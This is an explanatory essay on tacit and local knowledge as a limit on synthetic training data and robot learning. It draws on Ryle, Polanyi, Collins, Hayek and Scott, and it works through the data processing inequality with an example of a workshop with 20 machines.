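# Tacit and local knowledge as a limit on automated data generation, and whether robots with sensors could acquire it

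## What are tacit knowledge, local knowledge and automated data generation?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps could not. For example, most adults can ride a bicycle, but very few can explain how they stay up. Local knowledge is knowledge of the circumstances of one place, machine, group or moment, such as which of a workshop's two lathes is out of order this morning. Both matter to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train AI systems on recorded examples, and people often use such knowledge without leaving a record.

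Developers who run short of examples can generate more with language models, simulators or programs that play against themselves. This is called automated data generation, and the examples it produces are called synthetic data. Can synthetic data replace knowledge that nobody recorded? If not, could robots with cameras, force sensors and touch sensors gather it? The answers depend partly on engineering and partly on what kind of knowledge is missing. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have studied the differences between kinds of knowledge since at least the 1940s.

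### Skill and the limits of telling

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that knowing how to do something cannot consist of knowing that certain things are true. He opposed the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some true statement about how to act. In his example, a clever chess player teaches a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can state, and the stupid player memorises them all. The stupid player may still play badly, because he has to notice which maxim fits the position and see how to apply it. A further maxim about when to apply the others doesn't help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end.

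Ryle thought people could write down some principles of a skill. Izaak Walton did this for fishing and Mrs Beeton did it for cooking with her recipes, and in his view both drew on people who could already fish and cook. Such principles help beginners, but on this account even every cookbook ever printed could not by itself give someone the ability to cook. That ability comes from exercises that a teacher corrects, until the learner can judge his own performance and fix his own mistakes.

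Philosophers still argue about the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether there really are two types of knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much recent writing misreads Ryle. Either way, a learner, like the chess player, can know all the sentences and still lack the ability.

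Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, made a different claim, that some knowledge cannot be put into sentences. His best-known statement of it, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell." He had already made the argument in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962). A cyclist may not know how she keeps her balance, or may be wrong about it, and still ride without trouble. Polanyi's explanation is that she attends to the ride as a whole (focal awareness) while relying on many small muscular acts that she does not attend to (subsidiary awareness). If she switched her attention fully to the muscular acts, her riding would break down.

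Perception works the same way in his account. Someone first learning to walk blindfolded with a stick feels it jerk against the palm. With practice, the jerks fade and the person feels the ground at the stick's far end. Recognising a face is another example. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was still only one clue among others.

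Polanyi answered two objections. The first is that engineers can film a skilled worker and identify the movements. He agreed, and added that this may even help in training, but he noted that the worker had the skill before anyone filmed it, and that a learner who masters the separate movements must still find the knack of combining them. The second objection is that teachers do pass skills on. Polanyi agreed, but said their instructions leave a gap that pupils have to close by their own effort, and that what they discover in closing it is what the teacher could not tell them.

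Polanyi also worked out a formula for riding a bicycle. A rider who is tipping over by an angle α while travelling at speed v should steer towards the lean, along a curve whose radius r satisfies

r ∝ v² / α

so that a faster rider takes a wider curve and a rider who leans further takes a tighter one. Nobody rides by calculating this. A machine with quicker reactions might, as the sociologist Harry Collins observed in a passage that Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, discusses at length.

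### Collins's three kinds

Collins thought that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covered cases with quite different causes. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) sorts them by the reason the knowledge stays untold.

**Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could tell but haven't. They may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Collins's standard example comes from the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design of gas laser, the TEA laser. No scientist managed it from written sources alone. Collins and Thorne (2026) give one reason in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, and someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too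 long. A long wire has high inductance, meaning that it opposes sudden changes in current, and this laser ran on sudden pulses. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, often without knowing why it mattered. Physicists later understood the reason and put it into words. Collins and Thorne argue more broadly that science keeps converting this sort of knowledge into text but never runs out of it, because new work keeps producing more.

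**Somatic** tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. It is hard to put into words because of the limits of human bodies and brains, so Collins (2007) argues in *Bicycling on the Moon* that this difficulty has no consequences for encoding the knowledge in machines.

**Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. A cyclist riding in traffic has to balance, but she also has to judge what other road users are likely to do and what they expect of her. Collins also uses the example of a master baker, arguing that machines can take over much of the baking but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he says that relational and somatic knowledge could in principle become explicit but that collective knowledge could not, "as far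 as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius may prove him wrong. He also insists that the three kinds usually occur together in real work.

Collins has shifted his view of machines somewhat. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he grants that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than older programs did, because they learn from a society's language instead of following rules written by a programmer.

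Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting with one another, which doesn't prove that the collective itself holds knowledge. Thornton objects that Collins shifts from a person's knowledge to the task itself, since whether a robot could balance by formula has no bearing on what a human cyclist knows. Thornton's objection seems right as philosophy, but it does little to reduce the scheme's usefulness here, because a developer mostly wants to know whether a machine can come to do the task by any method.

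### Knowledge of one time and place

Arguing against central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) points out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that general scientific knowledge is only part of the knowledge an economy uses. The rest includes "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, somebody knows that a machine is idle, or that there is surplus stock to use when deliveries fail. A shipper makes his living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

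Hayek argued that a planner can't collect all this knowledge through statistics. To produce a total, statisticians lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. The knowledge also goes stale, because circumstances change daily. He concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision, using prices to learn as much as he needs to know about everywhere else. Training data raises a similar problem. A developer who pools recordings from ten thousand kitchens learns a lot about kitchens in general, but not whether a particular kitchen has a loose tap.

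Local and tacit knowledge are different, but they are easy to confuse. Epstein confuses them in *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge*, a reply to Hayek. He argues that local knowledge must compete with formal methods and often loses, and his first example is computers overtaking the best human chess players. A grandmaster's sense of position is tacit but not local, because the board is the same in every city and both players can see all of it, as Epstein concedes. When the shipper wires a customer that a certain steamer has sixty tons of space and leaves on Thursday, he puts his knowledge fully into words, but it is still local because it is about one ship in one week.

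Festré and Østbye (2024), in *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy*, quote the economist Mario Rizzo as saying that people can hold local knowledge explicitly or tacitly. They add that Polanyi resisted sorting knowledge into types because he found a tacit element in all knowing, including the understanding of a plain sentence. The distinction between tacit and local knowledge is therefore useful but not strict, and plenty of knowledge is both, such as a machinist's feel for when a particular press is about to jam.

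### Making data instead of collecting it

In the simplest form of automated data generation, a developer has a language model write worked solutions, conversations or paraphrases of existing documents, throws out the poor ones, and trains another model on the rest.

Self-play uses no human examples. A program plays both sides of a game, at first more or less randomly, and adjusts itself towards the moves that led to wins. Collins describes such a system playing millions of games and surpassing every human within a day or two. He confines the claim to games "with exhaustively defined rules". This restriction matters because the rules determine which positions can follow from which and who won, so nobody has to judge the program's play. Software tests and proof checkers similarly check results in programming and mathematics.

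Physics simulators extend the idea to moving objects. An engineer specifies properties such as shape, mass and friction, and the simulator computes what happens when a robot hand closes on a mug. It can run thousands of these simulations at once without breaking any real mugs, but the engineer has to get the physics and the numbers right. If a control program performs worse on the physical robot than in the simulator, engineers call the difference the sim-to-real gap.

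A world model is a learned alternative to hand-written equations. Developers train a network on recordings, usually video along with the actions taken, until it can predict what a camera or sensor will register after a given action. They can then use its predictions to train a robot's control program. Its accuracy in a given situation depends heavily on what was in the recordings.

In robotics, a policy is the control program, a learned function that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movements. An embodiment is the robot's body, with its particular arms, hands and sensors. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot movements. Developers generally begin with pretraining, a long round of training on a large and varied dataset, and follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter round on one task or one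 robot. An attempt at a task is zero-shot if the robot had no training examples for that task. Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

Some of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while it records its own sensor readings and movements. Some is egocentric video, from a camera worn on the head or body of a person doing the work. Tactile sensors add measurements of pressure, slip, vibration or shape where the robot touches an object. Ryle wrote that experts cannot tell us what they know and can only show it. These methods can record much of what experts show, without anyone having to put the skill into words first.

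### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley. A dataset short on quantity needs more of what it already contains, such as encyclopaedia articles. A dataset short on quality shows the right skills at too low a standard, and could be improved by adding, for example, expert solutions to hard mathematics problems, or just by deleting the worst material. A dataset short on coverage lacks the skill or fact entirely. Forethought's examples are how to operate the machines in a factory, and how an expert builds a financial model step by step when the dataset holds only finished spreadsheets.

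The spreadsheet case shows that coverage can be poor even when data is plentiful. A company might own a million finished spreadsheet models but no record of anyone making one. Tacit knowledge tends to go missing this way because people keep the product and the instructions but don't record the work itself. Local knowledge goes missing because nobody recorded it or because the facts changed afterwards. Robot developers also run short of quantity and quality, and these problems overlap with coverage, since three clips of a rare repair are not much better than none. But coverage is the main difficulty here, because multiplying or polishing the existing examples does not obviously add what none of them contains. Even Forethought, which expects far more sample-efficient AI to close such gaps quickly, assumes that someone will still collect real examples.

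A dataset can lack a skill or a fact. Whether a machine can learn a general skill is a separate question from whether it can know a particular fact without observing it. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, may need to open a drawer whose weight and stiffness it has never encountered. Drawers obey the same mechanics everywhere, so practice in other kitchens or in a simulator might be enough to learn this skill. The robot may also need to know which drawer holds the knives. It can make a decent guess from experience of other kitchens, and that is often good enough. But the owner may have moved the knives last night, so to be sure, the robot has to open the drawer or ask someone who has.

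## Which capabilities depend on knowledge that was never written down?

Most skilled work needs both general skills and particular facts, but the mix differs a lot between jobs. A physicist building a laser mostly needs know-how that would work in any laboratory, whereas a foreman mostly needs to know about one site. Manuals and simulators leave out different things in each case, so it helps to consider several kinds of work separately.

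### Craft in science

Collins studied builders of the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. The hard part was working at atmospheric pressure, where electricity tends to cross the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly through it. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up, and announced its laser in early 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

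Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. Published papers were not enough, and neither were preprints or internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Visitors often went home, failed, and had to ask again. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser both failed. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

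Some of the missing knowledge was secret. Laboratories competed with each other, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but "not the whole truth". In other cases nobody knew what was missing. One version of the laser needed curved electrodes, and the laboratory that supplied the design passed on equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

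In Collins's later scheme this is mostly relational knowledge, since people could have put it into words once they realised it mattered. Taber (2013), reviewing the book that sets out the scheme, instead gives the craft that passes between laboratories as an example of collective knowledge. Both readings have some merit, because physicists eventually wrote down the right length for a wire, but a sense of which details of an apparatus deserve attention comes from years spent among other physicists. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compares learning science to learning a language or a culture.

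Collins later watched physicists struggle to reproduce a measurement. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time after being struck. They put the quality factor, or Q, which is higher the longer a crystal rings, at up to 400 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that nobody outside Moscow State had measured a Q above about 50 million before the summer of 1999. A Glasgow group visited Moscow for a week in 1998, then hosted one of the Russians for a week, and still failed. They got above 100 million only when he came back the following year.

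The Glasgow physicists learned several things by watching him. He hung the crystal from a much shorter thread than they did. On trial runs he pumped air out of the chamber for about half as long, saving the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also kept making tiny changes for days after they would have accepted the result. The Russians' book did show a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing for a schematic.

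A camera above the bench would have captured the thread and the pumping time, and robotic laboratories can log settings like these automatically. But the recording would not have shown which of the many visible details mattered. Simulation has a worse problem, because someone has to understand the physics before writing the equations, and one of the laser's developers had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked.

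Collins acknowledged the limits of his evidence. He chose a new experimental field, where few people had yet absorbed the craft, and he did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from published sources. By the time he wrote, one journal article had appeared with scale drawings, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow the article began by telephoning the authors to check that the tolerances were right.

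### Repair

In the 1980s the anthropologist Julian Orr studied the technicians who serviced Xerox's office photocopiers. Doty (2003), in *Transforming Capabilities*, reprints John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's 1991 account of one service call. The technician found a copier that produced many error codes and crashed whenever he tested it, but the codes didn't match the crashes. Xerox's training and manuals tied each fault to a code, so they didn't help, and the specialist he called in was baffled too. They could have replaced the machine, but this would have cost Xerox money and hurt both men's reputations.

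The technicians told each other stories about faults they remembered, adding what the user had noticed and testing their ideas on the copier. They continued through the morning, over lunch and into the afternoon until they had an account that fitted all the facts, and then they fixed the copier. SmarterArticles' *AI-Rich, Experience-Poor* (2026) quotes Orr's description of "a five hour effort" that produced a dozen anecdotes.

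Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* includes another of Orr's stories. Xerox had upgraded a circuit board in one of its copiers so that the board no longer burned out when there was a short in a dicorotron, a part that manages the electric fields used in copying. After the upgrade, a short made the machine crash and display the code E053, which meant a tripped circuit breaker and could have many causes. The manual's list of parts to replace for E053 left out dicorotrons. But if a technician ran the machine until it crashed enough times, a second code, F066, would occasionally appear, and the instructions for that code led straight to the faulty part. Two technicians had spent four hours discovering this, and one of them later told the other technicians.

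This knowledge is relational, since the technician passed it on in a few sentences. It was missing from the manual because the design engineers wrote the manual without the technicians. Someone building a simulator from the same designs could have included a shorted dicorotron, but only if they had thought of it.

Researchers at Xerox spent years building an expert system, an AI program for diagnosing faults, and showed it to some technicians in 1991. The technicians thought it was clever but not very useful, because its coverage was limited to common faults they all knew how to fix. The researchers then built a database called Eureka, in which technicians wrote and checked tips for each other. After two months of an early French trial, 40 technicians with Eureka had about 10% lower parts costs and 10% shorter service times than 40 similar technicians without it. This suggests that a good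 deal of unwritten repair knowledge can be written down if the people who have it do the writing.

Some of what technicians knew was lost when it moved into the Eureka database. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) compares Orr's account with later ones of Eureka and finds that spoken stories, which several people improvised together and which were often about customers, had become fixed entries on technical faults. Cox adds that each copier had its own history and surroundings, which a global database by definition cannot address. This seems slightly too strong, since a company could keep a file on every machine, but someone would have to keep each file up to date, and much of what belonged in it was never put into words. Orr saw one technician start a service call by going through the wastepaper bin, because the spoiled copies in it were better evidence than the customer's description of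 the fault.

In *Making matters speak*, Sanne cites research showing that workers in several technical trades, not just copier repair, relied on sensory cues, manual skill and knowledge of individual machines' quirks.

### Skilled handwork

The sapphire experiment also depended on grease. A film of fat between the thread and the crystal reduced friction, and the Russians' book recommended pork fat. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. Collins points out that there are no words for the right amount. One experimenter judged it by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, and said he had a feel for what was enough. The visiting Russian sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear instead. When the Glasgow physicists copied him, they found that this worked only for people with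 the right sort of skin, and their notebook included entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread".

This knowledge is mostly somatic, meaning that it is held in the body. A text can name the material and the movement but not the amount or the pressure. To simulate a thin film of lard, somebody first has to measure its friction. Video shows the hand moving but not how hard it presses. Touch matters even in familiar tasks, since people become clumsy at them when their fingertips are numbed.

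Handwork also takes a long time to learn. According to SmarterArticles, most American plumbers serve an apprenticeship that lasts four or five years and includes about 2,000 paid hours of practical training annually, although the facts of plumbing would fit in a decent textbook. This length is weak evidence about the skill itself, since it also reflects licensing rules and how often unusual jobs come up. Still, the trade probably wouldn't need anything like 8,000 hours of training if reading were a good substitute.

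### Running one site

A farmer may know that one field drains badly in its southeast corner. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* uses this example to illustrate Hayek's knowledge of time and place, and goes on to treat such knowledge as tacit. Hall (2026) gives a household example of tacit knowledge in *Connecting Business Intelligence to Artificial Intelligence*. Hall's refrigerator has to be opened with two hands, one pushing and one pulling, or the whole appliance comes out of the wall. A robot trying to bake cookies there without knowing this would fail before it got the eggs out.

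Neither example is really tacit, and neither is the sailing date that Hayek's shipper could wire to a customer. Hall's family warn their houseguests about the refrigerator. At most this is relational knowledge that nobody has yet passed on to the right person. A foreman often has similar knowledge, such as which gate floods after rain, which crane is slow to start in the cold, and which supplier always delivers late. Such knowledge is hard to obtain because it is true of only one place. Practice in simulated kitchens might teach a robot how to react when an appliance starts to slide, but not that Hall's refrigerator slides. Driverless cars have a similar difficulty with roads that closed an hour ago.

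In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes what happens when governments overlook such knowledge. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony measured forests by the timber they would yield, then replanted them to suit the measurements, mostly with Norway spruce in straight rows. Villagers lost the grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that the mixed forest had given them, none of which the foresters had included in their tables. The first crop of spruce did well, but the second grew poorly, partly because the first had relied on soil that the old forest had built up, and the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that would have renewed it.

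Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that such schemes push aside. In one of his examples, a ship's captain can cross an ocean using general seamanship, but near port hands over to a pilot who knows that harbour's currents, shoals and traffic.

A text can still help a good deal with local conditions if the reader, or the robot, can go and observe them. By tradition, Squanto, a Native American who helped the English settlers in New England, advised them to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. A calendar date would be wrong a few hundred miles further north, but Scott notes that the rule about leaves works very well across regions. It does so because farmers who follow it judge when to plant from their local trees.

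Local knowledge is not always better than formal methods. Besides chess, Epstein gives the example of financial traders who worked by instinct and lost out to computers that spotted price differences faster. He also cites baseball managers, who found that careful statistics could improve on judging players by eye. People with local knowledge can also be wrong, like the laser builders who thought their electrodes needed precise machining. Scott accepted part of this, remarking that people who can afford a washing machine gladly give up the art of scrubbing clothes by hand.

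Epstein's examples show that better analysis can replace local judgement, but not that it can replace local facts. The baseball statisticians could ignore a scout's hunches, but they still needed a record of what happened in each game, and someone had to be there to make it.

### Social practice

People at work also need to know what their colleagues consider polite, finished or safe. Collins suspected that the physicists he interviewed had an etiquette for visiting each other's laboratories. A visitor could ask about some details but not others, and could remember what he saw but not photograph it. Nobody seems to have written these rules down, and a newcomer would probably have learned them by causing offence.

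Xerox's technicians had firm ideas about when a job was finished. When they couldn't find a fault, they sometimes swapped in new parts until it went away, which they called "shotgunning". The copier worked afterwards, but they disliked leaving the job there because they had learned nothing and couldn't tell the customer what had gone wrong. A recording of the last five minutes of the visit might look the same whether they had found the fault or shotgunned it.

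Doty's example about safety comes from a meeting with a delegation from a police force in Southeast Asia. One officer had heard that a young man on his beat had bought a cleaver, which was an illegal weapon there. The rules required an arrest. The officer patrolled a single city block and knew the young man's difficulties, so he spoke to the family instead, and no crime followed. He still worried about having broken the rules. One good outcome doesn't prove that he was right, but his colleagues recognised the dilemma at once and concluded that such judgement calls largely decided what sort of police force they were.

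This is what Collins calls collective knowledge, and written records of it can be misleading as well as incomplete. Xerox's managers held that good service meant following the manual, so according to Brand one technician never wrote notes in his copy, in case an inspector took them as a sign of nonstandard work. He kept his tips on a separate sheet. A model trained on the official manuals and service reports would have learned how technicians were supposed to work and missed tips like his.

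Sensors would capture more of this knowledge than written records do, but not all of it. Cosmos Institute argues that even a recorded conversation is a poor guide, because somebody has already decided what to keep. In its example, a bank manager senses that something is wrong with a customer who wants more time to repay a loan, but the dataset contains the transcript and financial figures without the handshake and some of the pauses. This criticism is fair for tidy datasets but weaker for continuous video, which records pauses whether or not anyone thought they mattered. Video still doesn't record the standards people apply. An observer has to infer them from how people react when someone breaks them, which may seldom happen on camera in a well-run workplace.

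### Sorting the five

Two tests separate these capabilities. The first is whether a sensor could record the knowledge, which affects whether robots could gather it at all. The second is whether the knowledge holds elsewhere, which affects whether data from other places or from a simulator could be used instead. The answers below are judgements based on the cases above, and most real jobs fall into more than one row.

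| Capability | Main kind of knowledge | Could a sensor record it? | Does it hold elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft in science | Relational, with some somatic and collective | Mostly. A camera can record the set-up and the actions, but not which details matter. | Yes, in laboratories with similar equipment |
| Repair | Relational, and partly local | Partly. Codes, sounds and spoiled copies are recordable, but the diagnosis often depends on comparison with other faults. | Yes for the faults of a model, no for the history of one machine |
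| Skilled handwork | Somatic | Yes, if the sensors measure force and touch as well as movement | Largely, with adjustment for tools and materials |
| Running one site | Local, and often easy to put into words | Yes, if the sensor is there at the right time | No, although advice on where to look may |
| Social practice | Collective, and partly local | Behaviour, yes. The standard behind it has to be inferred. | General manners do within a society, but one workplace's rules may not |

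## Why might generated data be unable to supply such knowledge?

A data generator can draw only on its training data and any rules or equations its developers wrote into it. It can recombine this material endlessly, but if the material contains no evidence about a particular fact, neither will the output. For example, if nobody recorded which lathe in a workshop is out of order, a language model can write a thousand plausible descriptions of the workshop, and some will name the right lathe, but only by luck.

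A theorem in information theory formalizes this reasoning. It is a serious obstacle for local facts but matters much less for general skills, because people who use a skill leave traces of it in many places, even if they never explain it.

### The data processing inequality

Information theorists measure information in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information between A and B, written I(A; B), is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero if A and B are independent.

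Suppose a developer builds a generator from data D, and the generator has no other contact with the world. Call its output X. Then for any fact,

I(fact; X) ≤ I(fact; D)

so the generated data cannot hold more information about the fact than the original data did. This is the data processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which starts by counting the information in D and X together in two ways. One way is to count D first and then add whatever X contributes for someone who already has D. The other is to count X first and then add what D contributes. The totals must agree:

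I(fact; D) + I(fact; X | D) = I(fact; X) + I(fact; D | X)

The vertical bar means "given". The generator worked only from D, so someone who already has D learns nothing more about the fact from X, and I(fact; X | D) is zero. This leaves I(fact; X) = I(fact; D) − I(fact; D | X). Mutual information is never negative, so I(fact; X) can't be larger than I(fact; D).

Most generators also use random numbers to vary their output, but these add no information about the fact because they have no connection to it. Producing more output doesn't add any either. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) derives a similar bound for estimating the properties of a physical system, and compares generation to enlarging a photograph, which gives more pixels but no finer detail. Extra samples can still improve an estimate, but according to the paper they do so by smoothing the real data,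 not by adding information. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies the inequality to AI agents writing reports from the same evidence. However many reports they write, they add no information that the evidence lacked, although a later report may bring out something an earlier one missed.

The problem gets worse if developers train each new model on the previous model's output. The inequality then applies at every round, so information about the task cannot increase. Li and colleagues saw this with a model they were training to judge whether replies met a user's requirements. In one version, the model had to infer the requirements, and they repeatedly retrained it on its own judgments. It accepted fewer replies each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies had not changed and its individual criticisms still looked reasonable.

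### A workshop with 20 machines

Imagine a workshop with 20 machines, each with exactly one of eight quirks, such as a sticky feed or a guard that trips too early. The eight quirks are equally likely, one machine's quirk tells you nothing about another's, and nobody has written any of them down. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, so each quirk amounts to three bits and the whole workshop to 60:

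20 × log₂ 8 = 20 × 3 = 60 bits

A developer then has a model invent a million workshops of this kind. The model has no data about the real machines, so I(fact; D) is zero and I(fact; X) must be zero too. Someone who studies all million workshops still has a one in eight chance of naming machine 7's quirk correctly, and a one in 8²⁰ chance, or roughly one in a billion billion, of naming all 20 correctly. The closest invented workshop would probably match the real one on 11 or 12 machines, but nobody could identify it without testing the real machines.

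Suppose there is a five-minute test that reveals a machine's quirk. A worker or a robot can run it on every machine and settle all 20 in 100 minutes. The test succeeds because it brings in a new observation. If S stands for the test results, and the developer gives them to the generator along with D, the bound becomes

I(fact; X) ≤ I(fact; D) + I(fact; S | D)

and the added term is worth the full 60 bits. Li and colleagues call a training process "information-open" if it has an outside signal like this and "information-closed" if it doesn't. They argue that synthetic data improves a model only when the process is open. Random generation can propose many candidates, but something outside the model has to pick out the good ones.

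Real workshops are usually a little more predictable. Suppose the manufacturer's repair records show that half of all machines of this model develop a sticky feed, while the other seven quirks are equally common among the rest. The uncertainty about each machine then falls from 3 bits to about 2.4, so a generator trained on the records could supply about 12 of the 60 bits. The other 48 have to come from the workshop. That information also goes out of date, because a repair may cure one quirk and introduce another, and then someone has to run the test again.

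### What invented workshops can teach

The million invented workshops could still be very useful for teaching a robot how to run the tests. The generator assigned the quirks in each one, so a robot can practise feeding in a test piece, listening to the motor and naming the quirk, then immediately check its answer. After enough practice, it might need only five minutes with a real machine instead of an hour. If the generator had the repair records, the robot could also learn to check for a sticky feed first. It would still have to test machine 7 to learn what was wrong with it, but the testing would take less time.

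This works only if the invented machines respond to the tests much as real ones do. Training in a simulator with the wrong physics would result in learning the wrong tests. The inequality still applies, since the generator needs information about how such machines behave. But that information is far easier to get, because the manufacturer may have made thousands of the same model, and drawings, manuals and measurements from any of them will help.

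Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, argues that developers judge synthetic data by how well it trains a model, not by how accurately it describes anything. Some of the most useful examples are quite unrealistic. Robotics researchers have deliberately varied a simulator so widely that the real world might look to the model like one more variation. Medical researchers have trained a model on generated scans of rare brain tumours and then used it to recognise real ones. Such scans can help a model learn what the tumours look like, but a doctor still has to scan a patient to find out whether that patient has one.

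In practice, developers often don't collect anything about the people or places they are generating data for. Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, in *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, examined 52 conference papers on generating text. Only one started from the circumstances of a specific group of users, online shoppers in regions with low English proficiency who often misspelled their searches. Other papers treated diversity as variation on a general problem, for example by producing data for speakers of a language without looking into what those speakers needed. The papers run only to 2024, so practice may have improved since. Information theory did not force these omissions, since the developers could have asked the users.

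### When the rules already hold the answer

The inequality counts information as though anyone who has the data can work out everything that follows from it, however long the calculation takes, which no real learner can do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning method can both be described briefly, so by the usual measures self-play produced almost no information. Yet AlphaZero ended up with megabytes of learned numbers in its network and played better than any human.

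The inequality still holds, because the rules of chess already determine which positions are won, lost or drawn. Nobody could calculate most of the answers directly, and self-play used a lot of computing power to extract some of what the rules implied. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity even though it can't increase information in the older sense.

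The researchers tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Rule 15 produced a simple repeating pattern, which the model learned quickly. Rule 30 produced output so close to random that the model made no progress. Rule 54 produced a mixture of order and disorder, and the model kept improving as it used more computing power. The three rules are equally simple, so a short program can generate a lot of material worth learning from, but it can also generate noise.

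Some unwritten knowledge about machines can be deduced from their designs, much as good chess moves can be deduced from the rules. With enough patience, someone at Xerox could have worked out from the designs that a shorted dicorotron would crash the upgraded copiers, but not which customer's copier had the short on a particular morning. Finzi and colleagues list configuration files full of random keys and arbitrary on-off settings as data with almost nothing to learn. A list of which machine has which quirk is very similar, so even by their more generous measure, generated data has little chance of supplying it.

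Extracting answers from rules also requires a way to check the answers. Li and colleagues say that progress with synthetic data is fastest in mathematics and programming, where the checks are automatic. Physical work often needs a physical check, such as a robot switching on a repaired machine to see whether it runs. Social standards are harder to check, since deciding whether Collins's baker has made an acceptable loaf means asking the people who will eat it. A developer could use another model as the judge, but that model's standards come from its training data and may not suit the bakery's customers.

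### Polanyi's paradox

The inequality also doesn't limit what a learner can get from traces of skill already in the data. Economists used to think that unexplained skills would be very hard to automate, because a programmer had to understand each step of a task before writing a program for it. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) names this difficulty after Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell.

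One of Autor's examples is recognising a chair. A programmer might write a rule that a chair has legs, a seat and a back, but this excludes chairs without backs. If the programmer drops the back from the rule, it includes tables. Any schoolchild can tell the difference, but nobody can say exactly how. Machine learning offers what Autor calls an "end-run" around the paradox. Developers give a program many labelled pictures, and it works out statistically which features make something likely to be a chair, so nobody has to state the rule.

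Autor contrasts machine learning with an older approach, environmental control, in which engineers change the workplace so that the machine needs less judgement. This control lets robots fit windscreens on assembly lines, while human technicians replace broken ones on cars already in use. In Amazon's warehouses, robots carried whole shelves across a level floor to human workers, who picked out the goods. Google's driverless car, as Autor described it in 2014, compared its sensor readings with maps on which people had marked every road, sign and signal in advance. When these local facts had changed, as with an unexpected detour, the car signalled for its human operator to take over.

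Machine learning has taken over many tasks for which nobody could write the rules, so people's inability to explain a skill doesn't show that a machine can't learn it. In 2014, Autor wrote that computers were often worse than preschool children at forming a hypothesis or organising a closet. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) argues that AI could combine rules with acquired experience and so help more workers make decisions that only doctors, lawyers and other experts make now. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, a short note on whether AI could run a planned economy, mentions the objection that tacit knowledge may be a "god of the gaps", because people keep pointing to skills that supposedly only humans can have and developers then automate them with data and algorithms.

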